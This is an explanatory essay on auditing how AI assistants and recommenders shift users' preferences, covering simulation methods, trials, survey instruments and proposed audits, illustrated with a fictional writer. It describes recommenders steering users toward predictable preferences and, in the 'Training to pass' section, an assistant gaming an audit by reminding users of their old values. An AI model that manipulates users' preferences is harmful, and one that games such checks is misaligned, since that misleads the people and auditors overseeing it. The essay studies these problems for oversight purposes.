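What people say they want from AI therefore seems fairly stable, but this was an easy test to pass because participants saw their old answer first and weren't asked to write a new one. When invited to edit the statement, 46.8% did. At least 206 people therefore both endorsed their old statement and changed it, though some only tidied the wording. The statements were also general, so Ruth could ask for an "honest and polite" assistant on both dates while coming to care much less about honesty. Because most participants had increased their use of AI, the study can't show how their statements would have changed without it.

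### Inferring preferences from choices

One way to estimate what a user would have wanted without the assistant is to model how users' preferences change and run the model with a different system. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed such a method for recommender systems, which show a user a list of items and record what she picks.

The method first infers her preferences from her choices. It values each item with a weighted sum, as in Ruth's rating, and assumes that

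P(she picks x) ∝ (share of x in the list) × e^(β × value of x),

where β expresses how reliably she picks what she values most. Suppose half of a list is candid feedback, half is reassuring, and β is 1. If Ruth picks candid items 73% of the time, they must be worth one point more to her, because e¹ is about 2.7 and odds of 2.7 to 1 are the same as 73%.

Next, a neural network learns how preferences develop. It predicts the user's next preferences from the history of lists and choices so far. The choice rule converts these preferences into a prediction of her next pick, and training adjusts the network by comparing that prediction with her actual pick. Her preferences therefore never have to be observed directly. With enough histories, the network could learn, for example, that people who see a lot of gentle feedback go on to choose more of it.

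The researchers can then simulate a recommender that nobody has used yet. The network predicts the user's preferences, the new recommender offers a list, and the simulated user picks an item, which the simulation adds to her history. Repeating these steps gives one possible future, and running the simulation many times gives a range of possible futures.

A forward simulation starts from the user as she is now, after any influence has already happened, so the paper also describes a way to "turn back time". One network estimates a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and another simulates how those preferences would have developed if she had used a different system from the start. This is the part of the method that comes closest to estimating what Ruth would have wanted without the assistant.

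### Safe shifts

The last step compares the simulated changes with "safe shifts", which are changes that the designers are willing to trust. This spares them from having to define every harmful change. Carroll and colleagues measure the distance from a safe shift as

D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ].

Here xₜ is the item the user picked at step t and uₜ is her preferences at that step, both under the system being tested, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what her preferences would have been under the safe shift. E averages over possible runs, and Σ sums over the steps. Because both terms use the same items, D measures how much more she values the items she picked than she would have under the safe shift.

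On day 90, Ruth rates the replies 7.2, and her counterfactual self would rate them 6.0, so that day adds 1.2 to D. If the safe shift is instead no change from day 0, that day adds 2.4.

D can be zero even when a user's preferences have changed. If the replies scored 6 for both candour and reassurance, Ruth would rate them 6 with any weights that add up to 1, so D would be zero however much her preferences had changed. A D near zero therefore means only that her safe self would have liked the replies about as much as she does. D would be negative if the system had made her harder to please.

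### Why a random recommender stands in for none

A feed has to show something, so researchers can't observe how people's tastes develop on a feed with no recommender. Carroll and colleagues use a random one instead because it doesn't tailor what it shows to the user, and because it doesn't give her a skewed idea of what is available. They call the changes that happen under it natural preference shifts. (Whether the resulting self deserves any authority is a separate question.)

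A random recommender can still influence people. If nine tenths of the feedback in a catalogue were gentle, it would show Ruth mostly gentle feedback. People may also stop using it. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) found this in an experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. From February to December 2023, about 2 million users got random posts, while 6 million kept their personalised feeds. Among the active Hindi-language users in the analysis, random posts cut time on the platform by 35% over a month. The most affected users moved to other apps, so another company's algorithm partly determined what they saw. The simulated users of Carroll and colleagues had no other app to go to. Political attitudes in Kalra's two groups were indistinguishable after the experiment.

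### What the simulations found

In their tests, Carroll and colleagues made the simulated users more predictable in certain regions of the range of possible preferences, which gave a recommender a reason to move them there. They then compared a long-horizon recommender, a short-sighted one that maximised only immediate engagement, and a long-horizon one with a penalty for departing from safe shifts. The table scores the items people chose by three sets of preferences:

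| Preferences used for scoring | Long-horizon | Short-sighted | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Those the user had at the time** | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 |
| **Those she started with** | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 |
| **Those she would have had with random items** | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 |
| **Total (from unrounded scores)** | 6.33 | 9.69 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender scored highest when judged by the preferences its users ended up with, and lowest when judged by the other two sets. Its total across the three scores was 35% below the short-sighted recommender's, which was 40% below the penalised recommender's. The penalised recommender was bound to do well on this total, because its training rewarded the same three scores. Its success shows that training can limit preference shifts, though here it got about 30% less engagement than the long-horizon recommender.

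These scores come from the users' true preferences, which a company wouldn't have. When the researchers used the learned model of users both to train and to score the long-horizon recommenders, the penalised one still scored higher. But the estimated total for the unpenalised one was 7.17, when its true total was 3.36, so a company relying on such an estimate could be reassured when it should be worried.

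### The assumption about choices

The method requires a known rule for how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues argue that some such assumption is almost unavoidable, because neither the preferences nor the way they change can be observed directly.

A wrong rule can make a change in behaviour look like a change in taste. Suppose candid feedback is always worth 1.1 points more to Ruth than reassuring feedback, but she becomes more decisive, and her β rises from 1 to 2. She will then pick candid items 90% of the time, up from 75%. If the company assumes that β is still 1, it will conclude that her preference for candour has doubled.

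In the simulations, the estimates stayed fairly accurate even when the choice rule was wrong, and the wrong rule predicted people's choices less well, which helped to reveal the error. Comparing predictions doesn't help when two rules predict the same choices. For example, Ruth's 90% fits equally well with a strong preference and a β of 1 or a weaker preference and a β of 2.

With real users, the system is usually changing too. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that when a recommender keeps learning, it is hard to tell whether the recommender has learned more about its users, the users have changed, or the recommender has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) gives an example from a field experiment on a video platform, where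 people's viewing changed after a campaign. A change in the recommender's model of its users explains this better than a change in their tastes.

### What has happened since 2022

No published study appears to have applied the whole method to real users or adapted it to conversation, though several have done parts of it. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) tracked changing preferences in real data to improve recommendations. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), that work mainly concerns shifts with outside causes. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) used experimental variation in Netflix's recommendations to estimate how real people choose, then simulated alternatives. Its choice rule therefore relies less on assumption, but the study was designed to value the recommendations rather than assess how they changed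 people's tastes. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) simulates how users would respond to different recommenders over ten rounds. It predicts engagement rather than shifts in preferences, and the paper warns against treating the simulator as an oracle.

Conversation is harder to model because the user usually has no list to choose from. Ruth reads one reply and types whatever she likes. Two recent tests of assistants, *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) and *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), include users whose preferences drift over many conversations. But the researchers scripted the drift to see whether assistants could keep up with it, so the tests can't show how much drift an assistant causes.

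A company could instead ask a language model to play the user. Kirk and colleagues tried this in *PRISM-X* by giving GPT-4o, which is now an old model, each participant's profile. The simulated users talked to the same four models as the real people and ranked them. Their combined rankings put the four models in the same order as the real participants' did, but they picked an individual's favourite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The real participants weren't fully consistent themselves, as the model they rated highest was the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time.

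Conversations with simulated users also developed differently from those with real people. Sycophancy on either side of a real conversation tended to produce more of it on the other, but the models became less sycophantic after a simulated user became more so. That is a serious flaw in a simulation meant to show where months of conversation might lead.

### A group without the assistant

Random assignment doesn't require modeling anyone's mind. The company could find 2,000 people who want the assistant, give it to a randomly chosen half and ask the other half to wait three months. Rejection letters, changes in fashion and noisy answers should affect both halves about equally. Suppose the average wish for reassurance, on a 100-point scale, rises from 30 to 50 with the assistant and from 30 to 40 without it. On average, the natural shift is then 10 points and the induced shift is also 10. Most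 of the month-long and week-long trials of what people want from assistants compared assistant versions or conversation topics, but the sycophancy trial by Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without AI.

The average shift in users' preferences can be small even when individual preferences change a lot. If the assistant moves half its users up 10 points and the other half down 10, the average induced shift is (10 − 10) / 2 = 0, the same as if it had affected nobody. The influence budget proposed in *Constructive Alignment* has the same weakness because it compares expected preferences with and without the system, so opposite shifts can cancel out.

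The spread of scores can sometimes reveal an effect. If everyone would have scored 50 without the assistant, a split between 40 and 60 among users who had it shows that it changed their scores. But suppose half the users would have scored 40 without the assistant and half 60, and the assistant makes them swap places. Every user's score has moved 20 points, yet the trial's two groups, with and without the assistant, have the same average and the same spread.

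If the company could predict who was likely to move in which direction, it would find the swap by comparing smaller groups. For example, it could look separately at people who initially wanted criticism and those who initially wanted comfort. Even then, it would only have an average for people like Ruth, because nobody can both give her the assistant and withhold it over the same 90 days.

### People who won't or can't go back

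Some people won't join a trial if they might have to do without AI. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much AI speeds up software developers, a growing number declined to take part for this reason. METR believes this probably made its estimate of the speed-up too low. A trial of preferences could have a similar bias, since the people an assistant has changed most may be the least willing to give it up.

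Taking an assistant away from existing users also does not necessarily show what they would have wanted if they had never had it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved users' political opinions to the right, but according to the University of St. Gallen, switching it off had no effect on their attitudes. One likely reason is that the algorithm had also changed whom people followed. Nature Asia reports that users with the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative activists, and that switching it off did little to change whom they followed.

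Taking an assistant away from its users can miss its effect on their preferences if that effect lasts. Suppose a year with an assistant has moved its users from 50 to 60 on some scale, and they stay at 60 after a month without it. A trial that took it away from half of them for that month would compare 60 with 60 and find no effect, although the assistant had shifted their preferences by 10 points. Recruiting people who have never used AI would avoid this problem, but they are getting scarce. By September 2025, only 2.1% of the *PRISM-X* participants had never used a language model, and such people probably differ from everyone else in other ways.

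### Without the assistant, but with what?

The people in the comparison group still have novels to finish and quarrels to settle, so they will turn to something else. The size of the induced shift depends on what that is. Ruth's weight on reassurance went from 0.3 to 0.7 with the assistant. Suppose it would have ended up as follows with each alternative:

| What Ruth would have used | Her weight on reassurance on day 90 | Shift induced by the assistant |
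|---|---|---|
| **A search engine** | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **A blunt friend** | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Another assistant** | 0.7 | 0 |

All three figures can be correct. The zero means choosing this assistant over its rival made no difference to Ruth's weights, even though either one would have changed them a lot. That comparison is useful to a company deciding between two versions of its product. A government that wants to know how AI is changing people needs a comparison with life without any assistant, and a school thinking of replacing tutors needs a comparison with tutors.

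Researchers can assign everyone in the comparison group the same alternative, which makes the result easy to interpret but may not match what people would do on their own. Letting people choose is more realistic, but researchers then need to record what they used. Suppose an assistant moves its users by 10 points, and 40% of the comparison group use a rival with the same effect without the researchers knowing. The comparison group then moves by an average of 4 points because of the rival, and the trial finds a difference of only 6.

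People who don't use AI may still be affected by those who do. Ruth's friend might start softening her comments because everyone else now gets gentle ones from an assistant, or she might paste the chapter into an assistant and pass on its reply. If AI use by the people around them moves everyone by 5 points, and using an assistant oneself adds another 3, a trial that randomises individuals will detect only the 3. People's standards for AI answers may already be shifting in this way, since people who joined Chatbot Arena later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

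Kalra's experiment largely avoided this problem. Only 1% of the platform's users got random posts, so creators had no reason to change their posts, and users rarely followed one another. The effects of assistants are harder to isolate because people use them to write to each other. Researchers could randomise whole workplaces or schools instead of individuals, so that people without the assistant also have colleagues or classmates without it. That would capture influence within each group, but everyone in the trial would still read, watch and talk to people outside it who use AI.

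## How would an audit for preference drift work?

A preference drift audit is a planned check of whether, how far and why users' standards of judgement have moved while using an assistant. A randomised trial can estimate the average change an assistant causes, but to learn what happened to a particular user, such as Ruth, a company has to follow that user over time. As of December 2026, no AI company, outside auditor or regulator appears to run such an audit. Most of the parts exist, though, and medical researchers have tested several of them because they have long had to interpret patients' ratings of their own health.

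### Before the first chapter

An auditor can record Ruth's original standard only before she starts using the assistant. The auditor should begin with her priorities, first asking an open question, such as what would make comments on her novel helpful, because a ready-made list would suggest an answer. Ruth then divides 100 points among the things she named, as patients do in one questionnaire about the areas of life that matter most to them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) recommends surveys and structured prompts for learning people's priorities, because their behaviour on a platform can hide their longer-term values.

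Next, Ruth rates a fixed set of replies that comment on another writer's sample chapter. The auditor saves them word for word because assistants' answers change often, and researchers usually can't go back and see what a model told people in the past (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Some of the comments should be very blunt and some very gentle, even if the assistant rarely writes that way. An outside editor scores each one for candour and reassurance. Medical researchers have asked patients to rate fixed descriptions several months apart, but no published study appears to have done the same with people before and after they started using an assistant.

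Ruth also writes down which changes in herself she would welcome. She might want to be less afraid of criticism but hate to need praise in order to write. She should also be able to say that she is open to changes she can't yet describe. Without that option, the audit would count Bill's love of string quartets against his assistant. Li and colleagues ask researchers to specify which changes would count as adverse and why, along with the possible benefits. Letting the user specify the adverse changes is only a proposal, as is the suggestion by Sharma and colleagues that assistants could check in with users from time to time, as people do in relationships. An assistant that has spent three months reassuring Ruth would be a poor interviewer, so someone else should ask the questions.

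### During use

To explain a change in Ruth, the auditor needs a record of what the assistant did. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) tracked how AI companions, chatbots that people use for company, behaved over time and found that they probed less as the weeks went by. Nearly all of the decline remained after the researchers allowed for changes in what users brought to the conversations.

The audit should record the assistant's replies, the amount of use and the effects on the user separately. Li and colleagues explain why by citing a four-week study by Fang and colleagues, in which people who chose to use a chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes. The researchers hadn't assigned the amount of use, so people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more. Similarly, if Ruth's tastes change most in the weeks when she writes to the assistant most, the extra use may not have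 caused the change.

### Ninety days later

On day 90, Ruth rates the fixed set again. The auditor mixes in comments that her assistant has just written on the same sample chapter, using its usual settings and memory. The auditor also removes anything that would show which comments are new.

Ruth may not recognise the old ones. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) describes surveys in which 9,472 people were asked the same question twice within a few minutes, with similar questions in between, and none of them mentioned the repetition. The questions were choices between two lists of attributes, which are easier to forget than a cutting remark about a chapter, but Ruth has had three months to forget.

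With the weights from the earlier example, her ratings would look like this:

| Comment in the fixed set | Candour | Reassurance | Day-0 rating | Day-90 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Even** | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| **Blunt** | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| **Gentle** | 2 | 8 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| **Typical of the assistant on day 0** | 6 | 4 | 5.4 | 4.6 |

*Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research* (Sprangers and Schwartz, 1999) describes three causes of response shift, and each would show up differently in Ruth's answers.

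A change in her inner scale (recalibration) would alter her rating of the even comment. That comment scores 6 with any weights that add up to 1, so a change in her tastes can't affect its rating. A rise to 7 would have meant that she had become a more generous rater or had come to expect less. Because the rating stayed at 6, the auditor can rule out a general change of that kind.

A change in her values (reprioritization) moves her ratings of the blunt and gentle comments in opposite directions, as in the table. In an example from Vanier and colleagues, someone left with permanent motor deficits by a car crash comes to give relationships more weight than physical functioning when she judges her quality of life.

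Reconceptualization would show up in Ruth's answer to the open question, where she might now list companionship. According to Vanier and colleagues, a person who has had depression may count exhaustion as part of mental health when she used to think of it as physical.

The company now has the 4.6 from Ruth's original table as well as the 5.4 and the 7.2. It can also say that her standard changed, but it still needs a comparison group to attribute the change to the assistant.

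### How steady is the yardstick?

The even comments work like anchoring vignettes, which are short fixed descriptions that everyone rates on the same scale they use for themselves. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) developed vignettes because people can mean very different things by the same answer. It quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people in Kerala, the Indian state with the highest literacy and longevity, report the most illness, while people in Bihar, which has very poor medical facilities, report the least.

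In one example, people say how much influence they have over the government, then answer the same question about five imaginary people who lack clean drinking water. One of them, Alison, backs a candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win. Another, Moses, can't vote and thinks nobody in government cares. If two people both say they have "some say", the one who thinks Moses also has "some say" is claiming less influence than the one who thinks he has none.

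The method assumes that people judge the imaginary cases by the same standard they apply to themselves, and that everyone understands each description the same way. An audit of one person also assumes that she reads each description the same way on both dates.

Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, asked 100 people with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis to rate 16 vignettes of imaginary patients. Three to six months later, 93 of them rated the same vignettes again. Average ratings were mostly stable, but individuals' ratings varied, with a standard deviation of around 20 points on a 100-point scale. For nine of the 16 vignettes, the agreement between people's first and second ratings was poor. Asking patients to think aloud didn't reveal whether they had changed how they judged. The researchers concluded that vignettes might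 not be suitable for detecting response shift, at least in these patients and with this questionnaire.

If Ruth's ratings were equally unsteady, her rating of a single comment could easily move 2 points on her ten-point scale without any change in her taste, which is much more than the fall from 5.4 to 4.6. Averaging over several comments reduces this error. If the jumps are unrelated to one another, the typical error in the average change is 2/√k for k comments, so she would have to rate about 25 typical comments before a fall of 0.8 was twice the error. Her rating of the blunt comment falls by 2.4, so three comments like it would be enough. Including extreme comments therefore makes it possible to detect a change of taste with far fewer ratings.

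The auditor should also repeat some questions within one sitting to measure how inconsistent people's answers already are. Across 53 surveys, Jenke and King found that an average of 23% of people changed their answer when asked an identical two-option question again, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. Better wording made little difference, and Jenke and King attribute much of the inconsistency to randomness in people themselves.

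That much noise can hide a real shift. Suppose one user in ten truly reverses her preference between day 0 and day 90. The other nine still give different answers on the two days 23% of the time. She gives different answers 77% of the time, because her answers match only when noise flips one of them. Overall, 0.9 × 23% + 0.1 × 77% = 28.4% of users give different answers. An audit of 100 people could not distinguish that from 23%, but an audit of 2,000 could.

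An auditor can also miss slow drift by comparing each week only with the one before. Ruth's weight on reassurance rises from 0.3 to 0.7 over about 13 weeks, or about 0.03 a week, and no single week would look unusual. The auditor therefore has to compare each new set of answers with those from day 0.

Methods from medical statistics are of limited use for auditing a single person. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* describes one that looks for growing gaps between the scores a model predicts and the scores patients report, but the method analyses groups and needs at least three rounds of measurement. So an audit of one user can catch a reversal like Ruth's but would probably miss a drift a quarter of the size.

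### Estimating the missing 4.8

The company still lacks the rating that the Ruth of day 0 would have given to the replies of day 90.

One way to estimate it is to fit a model to her day-0 ratings. If a is her weight on candour and b her weight on reassurance, the blunt and gentle comments give two equations:

8a + 2b = 6.2

2a + 8b = 3.8

The solution is a = 0.7 and b = 0.3. The new replies score 3 for candour and 9 for reassurance, so the model predicts 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.8.

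The answer is exactly right because Ruth is fictional and rates without error. If she had given the gentle comment 4.3 on a cheerful morning instead of 3.8, the weights would be about 0.68 and 0.37, and the prediction would be 5.35. That half-point error would almost erase the decline from 5.4. Having her rate more comments would reduce the error, but it wouldn't help with anything missing from the fixed set. For example, if the assistant has since learned to recall every character in her novel, the day-0 ratings can't show what she would have thought of that. Carroll and colleagues have tried a more elaborate version of this approach, but only on simulated users.

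Another way is to find people who resemble Ruth as she was on day 0. The auditor recruits first-time novelists who haven't used the assistant and who divide their 100 points roughly as she did, then asks them to rate both the old and the new replies. Their standards may have risen along with everyone else's since then, as those of newcomers to Chatbot Arena did. Suppose they give the old replies 5.1 and the new ones 4.5. They are 0.3 harsher than Ruth was, so the auditor adds 0.3 to their rating of the new replies and gets 4.8. The drop of 0.6 from the old replies to the new ones needs no correction if they are equally harsh on both.

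In this method, real people read the actual replies, so it doesn't depend on a formula for taste. But the recruits match Ruth only on the traits the auditor thought to record, and they have nothing at stake in the sample chapter. No published study appears to have used matched newcomers to estimate an earlier user's judgement of an assistant.

The easiest method is to ask Ruth whether her preferences have changed. Medical researchers have long used a similar question, called the then-test, which Vanier and colleagues trace to work by Howard and colleagues in 1979. After a programme designed to make them less dogmatic, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than before, although in interviews they called the programme beneficial. Howard and colleagues suspected that the participants' standards had changed. They proposed that people rate themselves after such a programme and then immediately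 rate how they had been before it, so that both ratings should come from the same standard.

In Ruth's table, a then-test corresponds to the 4.6, since it applies the new standard to the old state. Patients need it because they can't feel last month's pain again, but Ruth can reread the old replies. To get the 4.8, she has to apply her old standard to new replies, so she must remember how she used to judge, rather than an event.

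Even the easier task gives people trouble. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, asked 24 people with cancer to think aloud as they answered seven questions before and after radiotherapy. At the second interview, typically about six weeks after the first, the patients also took a then-test, which asked how they had been at the start. Only 60 of 162 then-test answers referred to the same period as the original answer and described it in a similar way. One woman who said at the first interview that she worried "very much" later recalled worrying "a little".

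The two answers from the second interview did not share a standard either. Patients changed their basis of comparison 83 times between those two answers and 70 times between the answers before and after treatment. The sample was small and the researchers counted differences strictly, but the result goes against the main reason for using a then-test.

Some patients seem to have inferred how they used to be from how they are now, using a theory about how they must have changed. Ruth could easily do the same. If she believes the assistant has taught her to be kinder to herself, she may imagine her old self as harsher than she was and say that she would have given the new replies a 3. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of patients who had knee ligament surgery, states that no valid method separates a changed standard from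 a faulty memory. The study therefore ignored differences below 10 points out of 100. That threshold equals a full point on Ruth's scale, which is larger than the 0.6-point decline.

The model and the newcomers are therefore more reliable, and using both helps because their errors have different causes. If they give 4.7 and 4.9, the company has good evidence that the replies got worse by Ruth's first standard. If they give 4.5 and 5.8, it doesn't know whether the replies got worse. Asking Ruth is still useful for learning how she experienced the change, which is how Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues recommend using retrospective questions.

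### How much drift is too much?

Once an auditor has measured a shift, someone has to decide whether it matters. One option is to apply bounded influence, the budget and cap that Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* proposes for an assistant's influence. One of the units the paper lists for these limits is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of shares are, from 0 bits when they are identical to 1 bit when they have nothing in common.

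To calculate it for Ruth, we compare each set of weights with the average of the two. Her weights went from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7, so the average is 0.5 and 0.5. For the first set,

0.7 × log₂(0.7 / 0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3 / 0.5) = 0.340 − 0.221 ≈ 0.12.

The second set mirrors the first, so it gives the same figure. The divergence is the mean of the two, about 0.12 bits.

However, the paper measures the shift from where preferences would have been under the baseline, not from day 0. If Ruth's weights would have drifted to 0.5 each without the assistant, the divergence is only about 0.03 bits. That is about a quarter of the divergence from day 0, while straight-line distance, which the paper also allows, would fall only by half. A developer could therefore make small shifts look smaller by choosing divergence as the measure. The formula limits the size of the gap at each step, so an assistant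 could use the whole allowance in one day, even though the paper describes the cap as a limit on how fast preferences change.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that choosing the limits, the unit and the baseline involves value judgements. No one seems well placed to make them. A developer has a commercial reason to set a generous limit. A government that set the limit would be deciding how far its citizens may change their minds, which many people would find more alarming than the assistant itself. Ruth could set her own limit, but she can't know on day 0 what a change of 0.05 bits would be like.

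A figure based on evidence about ordinary influence might be less arbitrary. If first-time novelists in writing groups typically shifted by 0.04 bits in three months, a shift three times as large would be a reason to investigate, but not to condemn the assistant, because Bill's and Ruth's weights swapped in exactly the same way and both shifts are 0.12 bits. Topp and colleagues note a similar dispute in medicine over whether a patient's changed standard is a bias in the data or a desirable adaptation to her disease. Some of the causes may also lie outside the record, because assistants mostly have no access to the experiences that transform people's values, as Tomašev and colleagues point out.

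The list of welcome changes is more useful here than the measured distance. Ruth wrote on day 0 that she would hate to need praise in order to write. If her answers now suggest that she does, the company has a specific reason for concern that no measure of distance could provide.

Another limit in *Constructive Alignment*, reflective endorsement, relies on the final self. The condition is

D(τ; θ_T) < ε,

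where τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, D is how dissatisfied she is when she looks back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. D is high if she would have preferred some readily available alternative. Suppose the alternative was for the assistant to go on writing as it did on day 0. The final Ruth rates those replies 4.6 and the ones she got 7.2, so she has no regrets and the assistant passes. The Ruth of day 0 would have rated them 5.4 and 4.8, and would have preferred the alternative.

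The result depends entirely on the judgment of a person whose preferences the assistant may have already changed. Kanwal and Tran mention that a person could instead give her endorsement over a period of time, but asking Ruth every day from day 60 to day 90 wouldn't help if her tastes had changed by day 50. They also combine this test with others, including a rule against making people's factual beliefs less accurate.

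### Questions that change the answer

An audit can change the preferences it measures. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them, and that the preferences they express depend on whether they have to choose, rate or name a price. Asking Ruth on day 0 how much she values candour may make her notice when the assistant's comments become less candid. She might then complain in week three and get better comments than a user nobody had asked. The company would find little drift in the audit and wrongly conclude that its other users' preferences hadn't drifted either.

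The company can measure how the opening questions affect users' preferences by giving those questions to a random half of new users and the closing questions to everyone. If users who answered the opening questions end up with an average weight of 0.55 on reassurance and the others with 0.60, the opening questions lowered the average by 0.05. The auditor can't track how individuals who skipped the opening questions changed, but their average shows where people end up when they start using the assistant normally.

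### Training to pass

A developer may find ways to pass the audit without reducing preference drift. For example, its assistant could start reminding users in week twelve how much they have always valued honest criticism. Ruth might then divide her points 70 to 30 again but still ask for gentle comments. This could happen even if the developer didn't plan it, because releasing whichever version did best in the audit could select for such reminders.

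The auditor can take some fairly simple precautions, like keeping part of the fixed set secret and replacing it regularly. The audit can also include a choice with consequences, such as whether a blunt or a gentle editor will read Ruth's next chapter, because she has more reason to answer that carefully than to repeat what she thinks she believes.

Making the audit independent is harder. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes that developers monitor their users as a group for gradual drift as well as sudden harm, and that people with no commercial tie to the developer review the decisions. It also proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement figures from those who design the features that affect users. But outside reviewers need data, and Belli (2026) warns in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that companies can take access away. Belli co-founded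 Twitter's machine learning ethics team when social media companies were opening their data to researchers, but where no law required that access, the companies could end it whenever they liked.

Someone should also test the audit before anyone relies on it. The simulated users in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* would suit this, because most have scripted preference changes and about a tenth never change. An auditor could try to identify the users who had changed without being told which they were. The scripts also return to the affected topic in at least three later sessions, because a changed preference can't be detected if it never comes up again.

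Many of an audit's flags could be wrong. Suppose an audit catches 90% of the simulated users whose preferences changed and wrongly flags 20% of those whose preferences didn't. With the same error rates on 1,000 real users, of whom 100 had changed, it would correctly flag 90 people and wrongly flag 180. Two thirds of the flags would be wrong, so the developer should talk to flagged users before changing the product.

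### What companies and regulators do now

The closest thing to an audit by an AI company is the month-long trial that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, which recorded whom people would confide in before and after daily use of ChatGPT. It was a single research project with volunteers, not a regular check on the product. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations covered far more people, but it looked for signs of harm within conversations and had no record of what users wanted beforehand. Sharma and colleagues list randomised trials and real-time monitoring as future work. Outside the companies, the Carnegie Endowment has called for systems that question models daily or weekly and track their answers. Such systems would document changes in the assistants, but someone would still have to track changes in the users.

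European law may soon give regulators a reason to ask whether AI assistants change what their users want. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* reports that ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to fall under the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act, and that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Its new duties include assessing and mitigating systemic risks, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). No regulator appears to have said whether a gradual change in users' preferences would count as a systemic risk.
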